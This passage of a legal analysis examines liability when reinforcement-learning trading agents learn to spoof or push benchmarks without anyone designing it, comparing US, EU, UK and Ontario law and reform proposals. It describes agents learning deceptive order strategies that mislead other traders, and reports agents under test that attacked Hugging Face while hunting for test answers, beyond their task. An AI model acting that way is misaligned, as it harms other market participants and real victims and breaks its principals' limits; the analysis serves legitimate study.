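No court seems to have applied these rules to a learned strategy. Assuming the agents trade where the rules apply, the most likely results are as follows.

| People at the firm | Agent that learned to spoof | Agent that learned to push a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Knew nothing after careful testing | Probably no manipulation offence | Probably no manipulation offence |
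| Ignored obvious warnings | Perhaps Rule 180.1 or section 10(b) | The closing-period ban, and perhaps Rule 180.1 or section 10(b) |
| Understood the pattern and kept the program running | The spoofing ban and fraud | The same rules, with a much stronger case, and perhaps price manipulation |
| Designed the training to produce the pattern | Much as if they had written it | Much as if they had written it |

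The spoofing ban would be very hard to apply to a firm that trained a program on profit alone, checked its returns and risk limits, and deployed it without knowing that it had learned to spoof. A prosecutor might argue that the firm intends whatever its program does, since the Seventh Circuit inferred Coscia's intent partly from his program. But this firm asked only for profit, while Coscia's program was evidence of intent because it reflected what he had asked for.

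Rule 180.1 looks more promising because it covers recklessness, so it matters how obvious the danger was. Byrd published his experiment in 2022, and law firms now warn clients about agents that discover manipulative strategies. A firm that lets a learning agent post and cancel orders freely would therefore struggle to claim that it couldn't have imagined spoofing. But the danger may not have been obvious just because the firm knew spoofing was possible, particularly if the firm tested for it.

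Recklessness also isn't enough on its own, because the rule requires a deceptive or manipulative act. Kirsch describes the deception in spoofing as the difference between the intent to trade that an order implies and the trader's private intent to cancel. When an algorithm has learned to spoof, there may be no such intent to cancel. A court could still find that the order falsely implied a willingness to trade, even if nobody was thinking about it. But King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, a summary for practitioners, treats proof that an individual intended to cancel as necessary in every spoofing case, whichever law the authorities use. If that is right, the lower standard in Rule 180.1 would do little to help the authorities when an algorithm spoofs without anyone noticing.

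The closing-period ban avoids this problem for the benchmark agent because it doesn't require deception. The CFTC interprets the ban to cover periods when cash-market prices help determine a futures settlement price, and counts a distorted relationship between a derivative and its underlying asset as a sign of disorder. The firm must also have shown at least reckless disregard for orderly trading, so a large move in the settlement price is not enough by itself. The agent in the 2019 experiment, which trades at slightly distorted prices throughout the session, would be a harder case than a program that buys heavily in the last two seconds.

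**The firm saw the pattern and kept the program running.** Suppose that on Monday an analyst shows the head of trading that 40% of the program's small orders trade but only 0.1% of its large ones do, and that the small orders do best while the large ones are displayed. He leaves the program running. On Tuesday he knows roughly as much about the orders his firm is about to place as Coscia knew about his own, and a jury could infer that he intends the program to cancel the large ones. He could use his earlier ignorance as a defense only for orders placed before he saw the analysis.

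He could reply that every market maker knows most of its orders will be cancelled. That is a good answer to evidence of cancellations alone, but not to the analyst's report, which shows that the large orders serve a different purpose from the small ones.

The details of the learned policy could still give him a defense. Thompson Coburn's *Was that trader really spoofing?* argues that the statute's words require an unqualified intention to cancel. Coscia met that standard because the Seventh Circuit found that he always meant to cancel his large orders. A learned policy may keep a large order in some market conditions and cancel it in others. If the policy does better when such an order trades, as in García Arenas's round trips, the order resembles the bids in *Radley*, and even a person who knew everything about the policy might not be spoofing.

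Knowledge can also support fraud charges. The defendants in the 2025 appeal argued that their counterparties had received exactly the futures contracts they paid for. Kirsch rejected this argument, citing *Kousisis v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision from the same year. The Court held there that a material lie that tricks someone into a contract can be fraud even without proof of economic loss. A firm that knowingly ran a spoofing program therefore couldn't defeat a fraud charge by showing that its victims sold at a fair price.

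In the benchmark agent's case, knowledge could support a charge of price manipulation, but the government would also have to prove that the price was artificial and that the agent caused it. Someone who leaves a program on because it makes money may not specifically intend an artificial price. Phillips's instruction to the banker was much clearer evidence of that intent.

**The firm chose the training.** A firm that picks a reward or a simulator *because* it produces spoofing has designed a spoofing program, by a slower method than Coscia's. Intent is harder to prove when the choice has an ordinary explanation. Firms that hedge normally reward a program for the combined profit on its shares and derivatives, but this also gives it the same incentive as the benchmark agent. Training it among simulated traders who trust every displayed order may be the result of laziness rather than intent.

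Any comparisons the firm made would be better evidence than the choice itself. Suppose it trained one version with the option payoff in the reward and one without, saw that only the first bought heavily at the close, and deployed that one. Its staff would then have known that including the payoff led to the heavy buying. If they had compared only profits, as in the earlier example of a firm choosing among 50 versions, they might have been negligent or reckless, but they would not have knowingly chosen the manipulation.

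A firm could also avoid finding out whether its algorithm manipulates the market. American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but carelessness is not enough. A manager who suspects spoofing and tells his staff not to examine cancelled orders faces much greater legal risk than one who never thought of examining them.

A trading agent built on a language model might record its reasons, for example by writing that it is posting a large buy order to attract buyers and will cancel the order before it is filled. From a person, that would be close to a confession. A program can't be guilty, so the note matters as evidence about the orders and about anyone who read it. A head of trading who received such notes every day would struggle to claim ignorance. If the notes sat unread among millions of log entries, they might be evidence of poor supervision or, if there had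 been other warnings, of recklessness.

A language model's harmless explanation for its orders deserves no more trust than Nowak's advice to his colleague. Courts didn't need to believe what the metals traders said about their orders, because they could compare it with the fill rates. They can do the same with a language model's explanation.

### The company and its supervisors

A company can be liable even if prosecutors charge no individual. In general, the law attributes to it the acts and states of mind of employees acting within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. A large firm can therefore be liable for a guilty trader, but if nobody at the firm understood what its program was doing, there may be no employee's intent to attribute to the company.

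Knowledge may also be divided among employees. An engineer might know that the program cancels its large orders, a trader might know about the option position, and a compliance officer might have seen an alert. Courts have sometimes added together what different employees knew, but they have been more reluctant to find intent to defraud by combining the knowledge of employees who each acted innocently. The defence that no single employee knew enough to intend fraud is much weaker if the three have shared what they know in a meeting.

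The CFTC can sometimes act against a firm without proving that anyone intended to manipulate the market, because it treats poor supervision as a violation in its own right. CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires firms registered with the regulator to supervise their business diligently, and Scopino examines how it applies to the staff who set up, monitor and maintain automated trading systems. The CFTC could use the rule against a firm that let a learning agent trade for months without examining its orders.

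This route has limits. A firm that trades only its own money may not have to register. A firm that tested its program sensibly may have supervised diligently even if the program later spoofed. In securities law, the Exchange Act lets the SEC punish a broker for failing to supervise another person who breaks the law. If no person broke the law, that provision may not apply, although separate rules on brokers' risk controls still could.

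Exchanges also have their own rules, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Rule 575 is among the broadest. It forbids a person to "enter or cause to be entered" an order with the intent to cancel it, and separately forbids sending messages with reckless disregard for their effect on orderly trading. The words "cause to be entered" fit a firm that switches on a program, and the recklessness clause could apply to learned spoofing without proof that anyone meant to cancel. Starkweather and Nelken quote the rule but mistakenly attribute it to the CFTC.

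### Official statements in 2026

American regulators have not yet said how they would treat a manipulative strategy that nobody designed, at least not in the statements that lawyers are citing. An April 2026 summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray mentions the CFTC's new Innovation Task Force and remarks by SEC chairman Paul Atkins about the risk that people will abuse technology in the markets, but neither changes the state of mind that a statute requires.

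Ropes & Gray advise firms to document what the users of a trading tool intend and to audit the tool's behaviour regularly. The advice is sensible, but the spoofing ban gives firms a reason not to audit. A firm that finds its program spoofing must stop it or risk prosecution, whereas it could more credibly deny intent if it had never looked. The recklessness rules and the duty to supervise encourage audits, but they apply to fewer firms or are more open to dispute, and their penalties are usually lighter than prison.

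## Laws that turn on effect or on what a firm should have known

A firm that never examined its trading program has a good defence under the American spoofing ban, because nobody at the firm intended to cancel its orders. That defence is much weaker in the European Union and the United Kingdom, where regulators can penalize manipulation without proving intent. Ontario's law falls in between, because it covers a firm that should have known about the manipulation.

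### The European Union's regulation

The main EU law on market manipulation is *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation. The wording below is from the 2014 text, which lawmakers have since amended. Article 15 bans manipulation and attempted manipulation. Article 12 defines manipulation in several parts, which differ in what they require about a person's state of mind.

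| Conduct | State of mind in the text |
|---|---|
| An order, trade or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price | None |
| An order, trade or other behaviour that secures an artificial price, or is likely to | None |
| Affecting a price by using a fictitious device or other deception | None stated, though deception suggests a deceiver |
| Spreading false information | Knew or ought to have known it was false |
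| Supplying false data for a benchmark | Knew or ought to have known it was false |
| Any other behaviour that manipulates a benchmark's calculation | None stated |

The ban on misleading signals covers spoofing. Because a signal only has to be likely to mislead, a regulator doesn't need to find a trader who believed it. One example in Article 12 is placing or cancelling orders by any means, including algorithmic and high-frequency strategies, in a way that creates a misleading signal.

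An annex lists signs of manipulation, none of which is proof by itself. One is placing orders that change the displayed order book and removing them before they trade, as the agent that learned to spoof did. Another is trading that moves a reference price around when it is calculated, as a program that pushes a benchmark does.

A firm accused of giving misleading signals or securing an artificial price has a defence if it establishes both that it had legitimate reasons and that its conduct followed an accepted market practice. It isn't enough that many firms do the same thing, because a practice is accepted only if a national regulator has formally established it for that market, after considering matters such as its transparency and its effect on liquidity. A firm whose program learned to spoof could say that it only wanted to make money, but it would still fail the second condition.

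The regulation's preamble adds that a regulator can still find a breach if it establishes an illegitimate reason for the orders. A bad purpose can therefore count against a firm, though the firm can be in breach without one.

### Criminal law and the United Kingdom

Intent matters again in criminal law. A separate directive, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 5 Market manipulation* (2014), requires EU countries to make manipulation a crime "at least in serious cases and when committed intentionally". It covers orders that *give* misleading signals, but not those that are only likely to. The directive sets minimum rules, so a country can punish more conduct than it requires.

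The regulation also let countries choose not to have administrative penalties for conduct that their criminal law already covered by July 2016. In a country that chose this option, the authorities might have to prove intent after all.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the regulation when it left the EU. *Market Abuse* (2024), from the UK's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), says that a person can breach the regulation without intending to commit market abuse. This is guidance, so a court could disagree, but it fits the text. The FCA can impose a penalty once it is satisfied that a person has broken the manipulation ban, and the provision granting that power, as Better Regulation reproduces it, does not mention state of mind.

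LexisNexis describes a criminal regime separate from this civil one. Under section 90 of the Financial Services Act 2012, creating a false impression of a market is a crime only if the person intended to create it. The equivalent offence for wholesale energy also covers recklessness, according to Better Regulation's *Regulation 4 Offences of market manipulation in wholesale energy products*.

### Oasis World Trading

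Ontario's Securities Act prohibits conduct that a person "knew or ought reasonably to have known" would create a misleading appearance of trading or an artificial price. The province's Capital Markets Tribunal applied this prohibition to spoofing on 21 July 2026, in a case against Oasis World Trading and its two directors, Zhen Pang and Rikesh Modi.

According to the Capital Markets Tribunal's *Reasons and Decision* (2026), more than 600 people in about 52 independent offices in China traded through the accounts of Oasis, a day-trading firm, and entered every order by hand.

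The Ontario Securities Commission alleged 643 instances of spoofing, 239 on Canadian markets and 404 on Australian ones. Its investigator had searched the trading data for cases in which a trader posted an order that improved the best price, someone at Oasis traded on the other side at the better price, and the first trader then cancelled the order unfilled. The trader usually cancelled within two minutes of placing the order.

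The tribunal upheld 568 instances, depending on who had been on each side:

| Who placed the two orders | Alleged | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| The same trader | 356 | 356 |
| Two traders in the office called G24 | 212 | 212 |
| Two traders in another office | 9 | 0 |
| Traders in different offices | 66 | 0 |

The Commission relied entirely on circumstantial evidence. The tribunal found it sufficient because the pattern recurred so often and so much of it came from a small group of traders. On one day in December 2018, five traders in G24 produced the sequence 92 times in a single security. In a chat, Modi had warned an office that all orders "MUST have the intention of being filled". Oasis suggested innocent reasons why traders cancel orders, such as breaking news, but did not connect any of them to a particular instance.

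The respondents argued that their traders' intentions were not their own. The tribunal replied that the respondents ought to have known. The trades went through Oasis's accounts, Pang and Modi were responsible for them, and Oasis had admitted to inadequate monitoring in a 2015 settlement. The tribunal also said it did not need to find that anyone had intended to manipulate the market.

Intent still mattered in deciding whether the orders were misleading. For the 61 Canadian instances involving different offices, the Commission argued that even a genuine order can mislead if its owner cancels it after it moves the price. The tribunal disagreed, holding that an order someone means to execute reflects real supply or demand, even if they later cancel it for a legitimate reason. The Commission therefore had to show that a trader never meant the first order to trade before it could rely on what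 the firm ought to have known.

Oasis won on another charge. It had traded with itself 10,511 times on two Canadian markets, and the trades had stayed on the public record, which the tribunal agreed was misleading. But Oasis's broker was responsible for removing them and had given Oasis the wrong settings. The tribunal found no breach because Oasis had reasonably relied on the broker.

The tribunal also held that Oasis's poor supervision was contrary to the public interest, although the statutory duty to supervise did not apply to an unregistered firm. The decision did not set a penalty. The Capital Markets Tribunal's *Order* (2026) gave the two sides until 8 October and 23 November to file submissions on sanctions.

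### If a program had placed the orders

A firm that trades through a program would find it harder than Oasis did to argue that it could not have known. It has one program to monitor instead of 600 people, and it can record every decision. Earlier alerts or test results could serve the same role as Oasis's 2015 settlement.

The harder step is showing that the order was not genuine. In Oasis's case the tribunal could infer a human trader's intention. When a program has learned to spoof, perhaps nobody had any intention about whether the large order would trade. A tribunal could decide that spoofing requires an intention not to trade. But it could also rely on another part of the decision, which treats an order as misleading if it signals demand that does not exist. If a program does better when its large buy order goes unfilled, the order does not reflect real demand for the shares, whatever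 the program's owners were thinking. The second reading seems better, since the first would make a spoof lawful simply because a firm had automated it.

The wash-trade ruling gives some protection to a firm that buys its program from a specialist. That protection may be narrow, because Oasis's broker had its own legal duty to deal with the trades, and a software supplier usually has no such duty.

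The 66 rejected instances suggest another gap. Suppose a firm runs two programs, one that cancels large orders and one that trades on the reaction, as Warlick's experiment made possible. An investigator could treat the programs as one trader if they share information, but if the firm trained them separately, their orders would look more like those from different Oasis offices.

The investigator's search method would also miss many learned spoofs because it covered only orders that improved the best price. Byrd's agent, for example, posted its buy orders slightly below the current price.

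### The same two agents

The laws differ most for a firm that tested its program carefully, found nothing wrong and did not know what it had learned.

| Law | Agent that learned to spoof | Agent that learned to push a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably no manipulation offence | Probably no manipulation offence |
| EU and UK regulatory rules | Probably a breach | Perhaps a breach, depending on its effect on the price |
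| EU criminal directive | No crime that countries must punish | No crime that countries must punish |
| Ontario | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |

A European regulator could rely on the misleading signal alone in the spoofing agent's case. The benchmark agent's case is harder because that agent really buys what it bids for. The regulator would have to show that the resulting price was artificial or that the agent had manipulated the benchmark's calculation. The rule against manipulating a benchmark's calculation doesn't mention state of mind, but a firm could argue that nobody can "manipulate" a calculation by accident.

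If the firm ignored obvious warnings, it would lose its best defence in Ontario. In the United States, it might face the rules that cover recklessness. In Europe, ignoring the warnings would not change the breach but would probably increase the penalty. If people at the firm understand the pattern and still leave the program running, they risk prosecution on both sides of the Atlantic.

European law therefore gives a firm less reason to avoid auditing its program, because a firm can break the law unknowingly. Some reason remains, because the regulation requires anyone who professionally arranges or executes trades to report suspicious orders, and a firm covered by that duty might have to report what its audit found.

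### How much a person was involved

Azzutti's doctoral dissertation on EU law, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (2024), divides manipulation involving AI into four scenarios by how much humans are involved. The examples and likely results below apply his categories to cases from earlier sections and to the EU rules.

| Azzutti's scenario | Example | Likely result under EU rules |
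|---|---|---|
| AI as a victim | Timber Hill's program | Possible breach by the people who exploited it |
| Traditional unintended consequences | A bug that floods the book with orders | Possible breach by the firm, but no intentional crime |
| Conscious misuse by humans | Coscia's decoy program | Breach, and a crime if serious |
| Autonomous misconduct by AI | An agent that learns to spoof | Probable breach by the firm, but no intentional crime |

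The regulation treats a bug and a learned strategy in much the same way, since the firm may have broken the rules in either case even though nobody wanted the result. The program's autonomy therefore matters less in deciding whether there was a breach than in deciding who should be held responsible and how severe the penalty should be.

Azzutti nonetheless considers the EU's rules inadequate. He argues that reinforcement learning can produce manipulation whether or not a person specifically intends it, and he attributes weak deterrence partly to unclear prohibitions and to liability rules that still vary too much. He proposes defining manipulation by the harm it causes and establishing several layers of liability.

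### Who is the "person"?

Article 15 applies to "a person", which includes a company but not a program. The obvious candidate for liability is the firm whose account sent the orders, as in the Oasis case. Individuals' liability is less certain. The regulation extends to people who take part in the company's decision to carry out the activity, in accordance with national law, but if the program learned to spoof, nobody made that decision. To hold individuals liable, a court would have to treat the decision to switch the program on as the relevant one. Those responsible for that decision could include the head of trading but perhaps not the engineer who wrote the reward formula.

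The preamble mentions people who develop software with a trader *for the purpose of* facilitating market abuse. That describes Coscia's programmer, if the programmer shared that purpose, but not a supplier of general-purpose learning software.

The preamble also says that a company does not commit market abuse if it took all reasonable measures to prevent the abuse and its employees committed it anyway. Read literally, this protects a careful firm whose trader manipulates the market but not one whose program does, because a program is not an employee. A court might extend the protection to programs by analogy, which would bring the EU result for a careful firm much closer to the American one.

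### When is a signal false?

Article 12 does not define a false signal, and every displayed order, including a spoofer's, can trade until its owner cancels it. A test based only on effect would cover too much, because an honest trader who cancels a large bid after bad news can mislead others as much as a spoofer does. For human traders, intent usually separates the two cases, so whether a signal is "false" can depend on intent even where the law does not mention it.

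Investigators can look for other evidence in the program itself. If it may hold at most 500 shares but posts a buy order for 2,000, it has displayed demand for four times as many shares as it may hold, whatever anyone intended. Investigators can also check whether the program estimates a higher value for an order that goes unfilled than for one that is filled.

That test gives the opposite answer for García Arenas's round trips. The demand is real, although the market maker chose the order's size for its effect on other traders. A European regulator could call the size misleading, but its case would be much weaker.

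The difficulty with the benchmark agent is deciding what the price would have been without it. Shearer and colleagues could run their market again with no manipulator, but a regulator can't rerun a real market and has to estimate that price from what happened.

### Penalties without fault

Under the 2014 text, each country's maximum fine must be at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover for a company, and at least €5 million for an individual. Regulators must also be able to confiscate the profits and impose fines of up to three times those profits. When they choose a penalty, they must consider the degree of responsibility and what the firm did to prevent a repetition. Fault can therefore affect the fine even when it was irrelevant to whether a breach occurred.

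Confiscating the profit seems fair even if nobody was to blame, but it does little to deter manipulation. If regulators catch one spoofing program in four, a firm that only has to return the profit when caught keeps three-quarters of its profits on average. Adding a fine of three times the profit raises the total penalty to four times the profit, just enough to cancel the expected gain.

Profit is also a poor measure of the damage. In the Michigan simulations, spoofing raised the spoofer's profit by only 4.3 but left the traders who read the order book 184 worse off. Three times the extra profit would be about 13, far less than those traders lost.

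A fine can't deter a firm from a strategy it doesn't know its program has learned. It can only make the firm search harder for such strategies beforehand, in addition to the testing that separate EU rules already require. If the firm has already done every test a reasonable firm would do, a large fine may mainly persuade it to stop using learning programs. Whether that is good depends on how useful those programs are, and a regulator deciding one case is badly placed to judge that.

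## Proposals for assigning liability, and the objections

European regulators can probably penalize a careful firm for a manipulative strategy that its trading program learned, while American regulators mostly cannot. Reformers have proposed several ways to close that gap.

Suppose a firm trains a trading agent on profit alone. It tests the agent's returns and risk limits but never compares how often its large and small orders are filled. The agent has learned to spoof, and nobody notices for 20 trading days. The spoofing earns the firm $100,000 and costs other traders $1 million. Under current US law, the firm has probably not committed a manipulation offence.

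### Liability for harm

In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, Fletcher (2021) argues that American law encourages wrongdoers to hide manipulation inside an algorithm. Liability depends on scienter, which an algorithm cannot legally have, and proving what the people behind it intended can be nearly impossible except in the worst cases. Fletcher would drop the scienter requirement and focus on the harm the algorithm does to the market. Under this approach, the firm in the invented case would presumably be liable, whatever its staff knew.

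If a surveillance alarm and other traders' losses were enough for liability, mistakes could be common, because an honest trader who cancels a large bid after bad news can do as much harm as a spoofer. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 market-making programs spoof, and a surveillance test catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. About ten of the roughly 19 flagged programs would be honest. Honest firms might protect themselves by posting fewer and smaller orders, which would make trading more expensive for everyone.

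A regulator could reduce these mistakes by examining a month of orders instead of one cancellation, and by letting the firm use its program's records to show that the orders were genuine. The regulator would again have to consider what the orders were for, but would not have to find a guilty person.

Dropping scienter may also not be enough. American law generally requires a manipulative act as well, and a spoof is usually considered deceptive because its owner means to cancel it. Michael Barr, Gabriel Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman have proposed reforming both requirements. If the law defined the act by how the orders work together, for example large buy orders that lapse while small sell orders trade, the firm in the invented case could have manipulated the market even if no one meant to cancel an order. But a program could learn to avoid any fixed pattern, as Wang's spoofer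 did when it learned to place smaller, more balanced orders.

### Liability for carelessness

Another option is to hold a firm liable if it was careless in building or supervising its agent. Ontario's "ought reasonably to have known" standard is close to this. American judges sometimes describe carelessness with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand, under which skipping a precaution is negligent if

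cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose the firm could have known that its agent had a 1% chance of learning to spoof, with a likely loss to others of $1 million, making the expected harm $10,000. Comparing the fill rates of large and small orders might cost $5,000, so the firm was negligent not to do it. Retraining the agent 50 times in different simulated markets might cost $40,000, so the firm could reasonably skip that. Under a recklessness standard, the firm would probably escape liability because it had no warnings to ignore.

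Hindsight can distort this calculation. A judge who knows that the agent did learn to spoof may decide that the chance was always 5%. The expected harm is then $50,000, and the firm looks negligent for skipping the expensive tests as well.

Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing a list of required tests in advance. Firms would then know what they had to do, but they might do nothing more, and an agent could pass every test while manipulating the market in a way the tests don't cover.

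Yadav (2016) makes a different objection in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*. In fast, connected markets, even small and reasonable risks can cause very large losses, so a negligence rule offers less protection. If the firm had run the $5,000 test and the test had missed the spoofing, the other traders would still have lost $1 million, and nobody would owe them anything.

### Liability without fault

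Strict liability would make the firm pay for the damage however careful it had been. A milder version would take away only what the firm earned from spoofing. In the invented case, the rules would produce these payments:

| Rule | If the firm skipped the cheap test | If the firm did every reasonable test |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for negligence | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Damages under strict liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
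| Surrender of profits | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Yadav also rejects strict liability. Predictive algorithms inevitably make errors, so firms would be liable so often that liability would be a poor indicator of who had behaved badly. A small error could also cause more damage than any one firm could pay for. The objection about frequent liability is weaker against a rule that covers only manipulative orders, since most trading errors would fall outside it.

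The second objection is harder to answer, because Byrd's spoofing agent collected less than 1% of what the deceived traders lost. A firm that had to repay all the losses would mostly be paying for gains kept by traders who had no part in the spoofing.

Strict liability gives firms a strong reason to look for spoofing. If the losses in the invented case build up at $50,000 a day, a firm that finds it after five days owes $250,000 instead of $1 million. A rule that makes the firm surrender its profits gives it much less reason to look, because stopping early would only prevent it from earning profits it would have to hand over anyway. An intent-based rule can even discourage looking, as the American spoofing ban does.

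The remedies can be combined. Azzutti proposes separate layers of criminal and administrative liability in the EU. Remedies could also depend on fault, with every firm surrendering its profits, careless firms also paying damages, and people who knowingly leave a spoofing program running facing prosecution. This would treat the hypothetical firm more fairly than any single rule, but a regulator would still have to show that the agent was spoofing.

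### A formal test of intent

One way to show intent is to apply a definition of it to the agent itself, by asking whether the agent would still have placed the order if the order had not misled anyone.

For example, the Q-learning agent in the first section came to prefer, in a neutral book, a large buy order worth 0.54 to a small sell order worth 0.4. If other traders knew that the large order would soon lapse and ignored it, the book would stay neutral. The best action there is worth 0.4, so with the same discount of 0.9 the large order would be worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, less than the small sell order. The large order was therefore worth placing only because it misled other traders.

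A program that really needs to buy 2,000 shares would pass the test because it would still post its large order if nobody reacted. It would probably pay less in that case, since other traders would not bid up the price.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a 2018 paper by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, contains a related definition. Roughly, an agent acts in order to bring about a result if some other action would have been at least as good had the result been certain anyway. The Q-learning agent would gain nothing by posting the large buy order first if the book were about to turn buy-heavy anyway.

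To run the test, an investigator has to recalculate the agent's values or retrain it among traders who ignore the large order. Replaying the trained agent in a market where nobody reacts isn't enough, because its table still ranks the large order first in a neutral book and the agent would post it anyway. Recalculating or retraining requires the reward formula, the training code, a simulator and the agent's inputs at the time of the suspected spoof. An investigator with only the finished program can try different inputs and see which orders it sends, but that may not reveal why it sends them.

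Rauterberg (2025) notes in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that researchers who study real trades cannot directly observe the strategy behind them. Regulators would therefore need to require firms to keep training records. Publishing the code would not be enough, since no one can tell from a neural network's weights why it placed an order. Fletcher also warns against relying mainly on transparency.

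The result also depends on the simulator. If its traders barely respond to the order book, an agent trained there may never learn to spoof, even if it would on a real exchange. A firm could also game the test by adding a small reward for every share bought. The agent might then post large buy orders even if nobody reacted, though the firm would sometimes end up with unwanted shares. Some orders also have two purposes. In García Arenas's round trips, the market maker benefits both from buying a share and from tilting the book, so the test has to compare a large order with a small one rather than with no order.

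Even a clear result would concern the agent, not anyone at the firm. Some scholars have suggested treating sophisticated algorithms as legal persons, but *Algorithms Acting Badly* argues that this raises unsolved problems, such as how to punish an algorithm. The article instead draws on corporate law and proposes attributing an algorithm's conduct to a company that controls it and benefits from it. The firm in the invented case does both, so under that proposal the spoofing would be the firm's own act.

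Attributing the agent's *intent* to the firm as well could lead to a fraud conviction even when no person meant to deceive anyone. That would be strict liability under the more serious label of fraud. The test seems more useful for deciding whether an order was a spoof than whether a firm deserves punishment.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of reform can point out that people still make the important decisions. Someone at the firm chose to reward profit alone, allowed the agent to post and cancel orders, and kept it running for 20 days. On this view, supervision duties and recklessness rules already cover those decisions, and regulators only need to enforce the existing law. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) takes a similar position on technology in general, opposing calls to "future proof" the law against AI.

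Some existing rules help to identify the people involved. FINRA's *Proposed Rule Change to Require Registration as Securities Traders of Associated Persons* (2016), which took effect in 2017, requires employees primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying algorithmic trading strategies to register. This gives an investigator someone to question, but that person may know nothing about a strategy the agent developed afterwards. It is also unclear who has "modified" a program that keeps learning by itself.

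A modest Australian proposal from Global Voices would confirm that the existing market integrity rules apply to AI-driven trading by mentioning it explicitly, while keeping the law technology-neutral. This would not settle what a regulator has to prove when nobody designed the strategy. Azzutti would abandon technology neutrality and, following the EU's AI Act, regulate trading AI from design to use in proportion to its risk. These requirements could prevent some manipulation, but applying them would mean deciding whether a simple Q-learning table counts as AI.

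Joseph Hall, a partner at the American law firm Davis Polk, thinks existing securities law is under too much strain. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) summarises a series of articles in which he argues that liability depends on linking conduct to people and assessing their intent and control. According to the summary, he wants Congress to act promptly rather than have regulators rely on trial-and-error enforcement, as they did with cryptocurrency. Congress would still have to choose among the rules above.

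Hall (2026) recalled in September that a system that develops a manipulative strategy no human designed had been a hypothetical in those articles. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that incident bears on whether such a system is still hypothetical.

According to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an isolated environment, and the task did not include breaking into a real company. Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο* reports that the agents were looking for answers to the test and that Hugging Face took three days to detect them.

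The attack is good evidence that agents given a goal can harm a real victim, not just a simulated one, by means nobody told them to use. This weakens any defence that nobody could have imagined such behaviour, particularly for a firm that deploys similar agents after July 2026.

The attack is much weaker evidence about markets. The agents placed no orders, moved no prices and were not trying to make a trading profit. Breaking into a company's network is also usually recognisable as wrongful from the act itself, whereas a spoof consists of orders that anyone may lawfully place. Byrd's simulated agent is closer to Hall's hypothetical because it learned to spoof. The attack also doesn't show that rival firms' programs would coordinate, another of Hall's hypotheticals, because all the agents were OpenAI's.

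Both sides of the legal debate can cite the incident. OpenAI acknowledged within about a week that the agents were its own, so a responsible company was easy to identify. Finding a person who intended the attack would be much harder. Chamberlain Hrdlicka reports that even Hugging Face's co-founder believed there had been no malicious intent.

Finding the responsible party may be harder when customers bring their own agents. Robinhood's customers can connect an AI agent made by another company to a dedicated trading account. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), this makes questions of responsibility and supervision immediate. If such an agent learned to spoof, the customer would have chosen its goal, the developer would hold the model, and Robinhood would see the orders. Strict liability for the account holder would fall on the person least able to test the agent or pay for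 the damage. A negligence rule could reach all three, but each could plausibly argue that one of the others should have noticed the spoofing.
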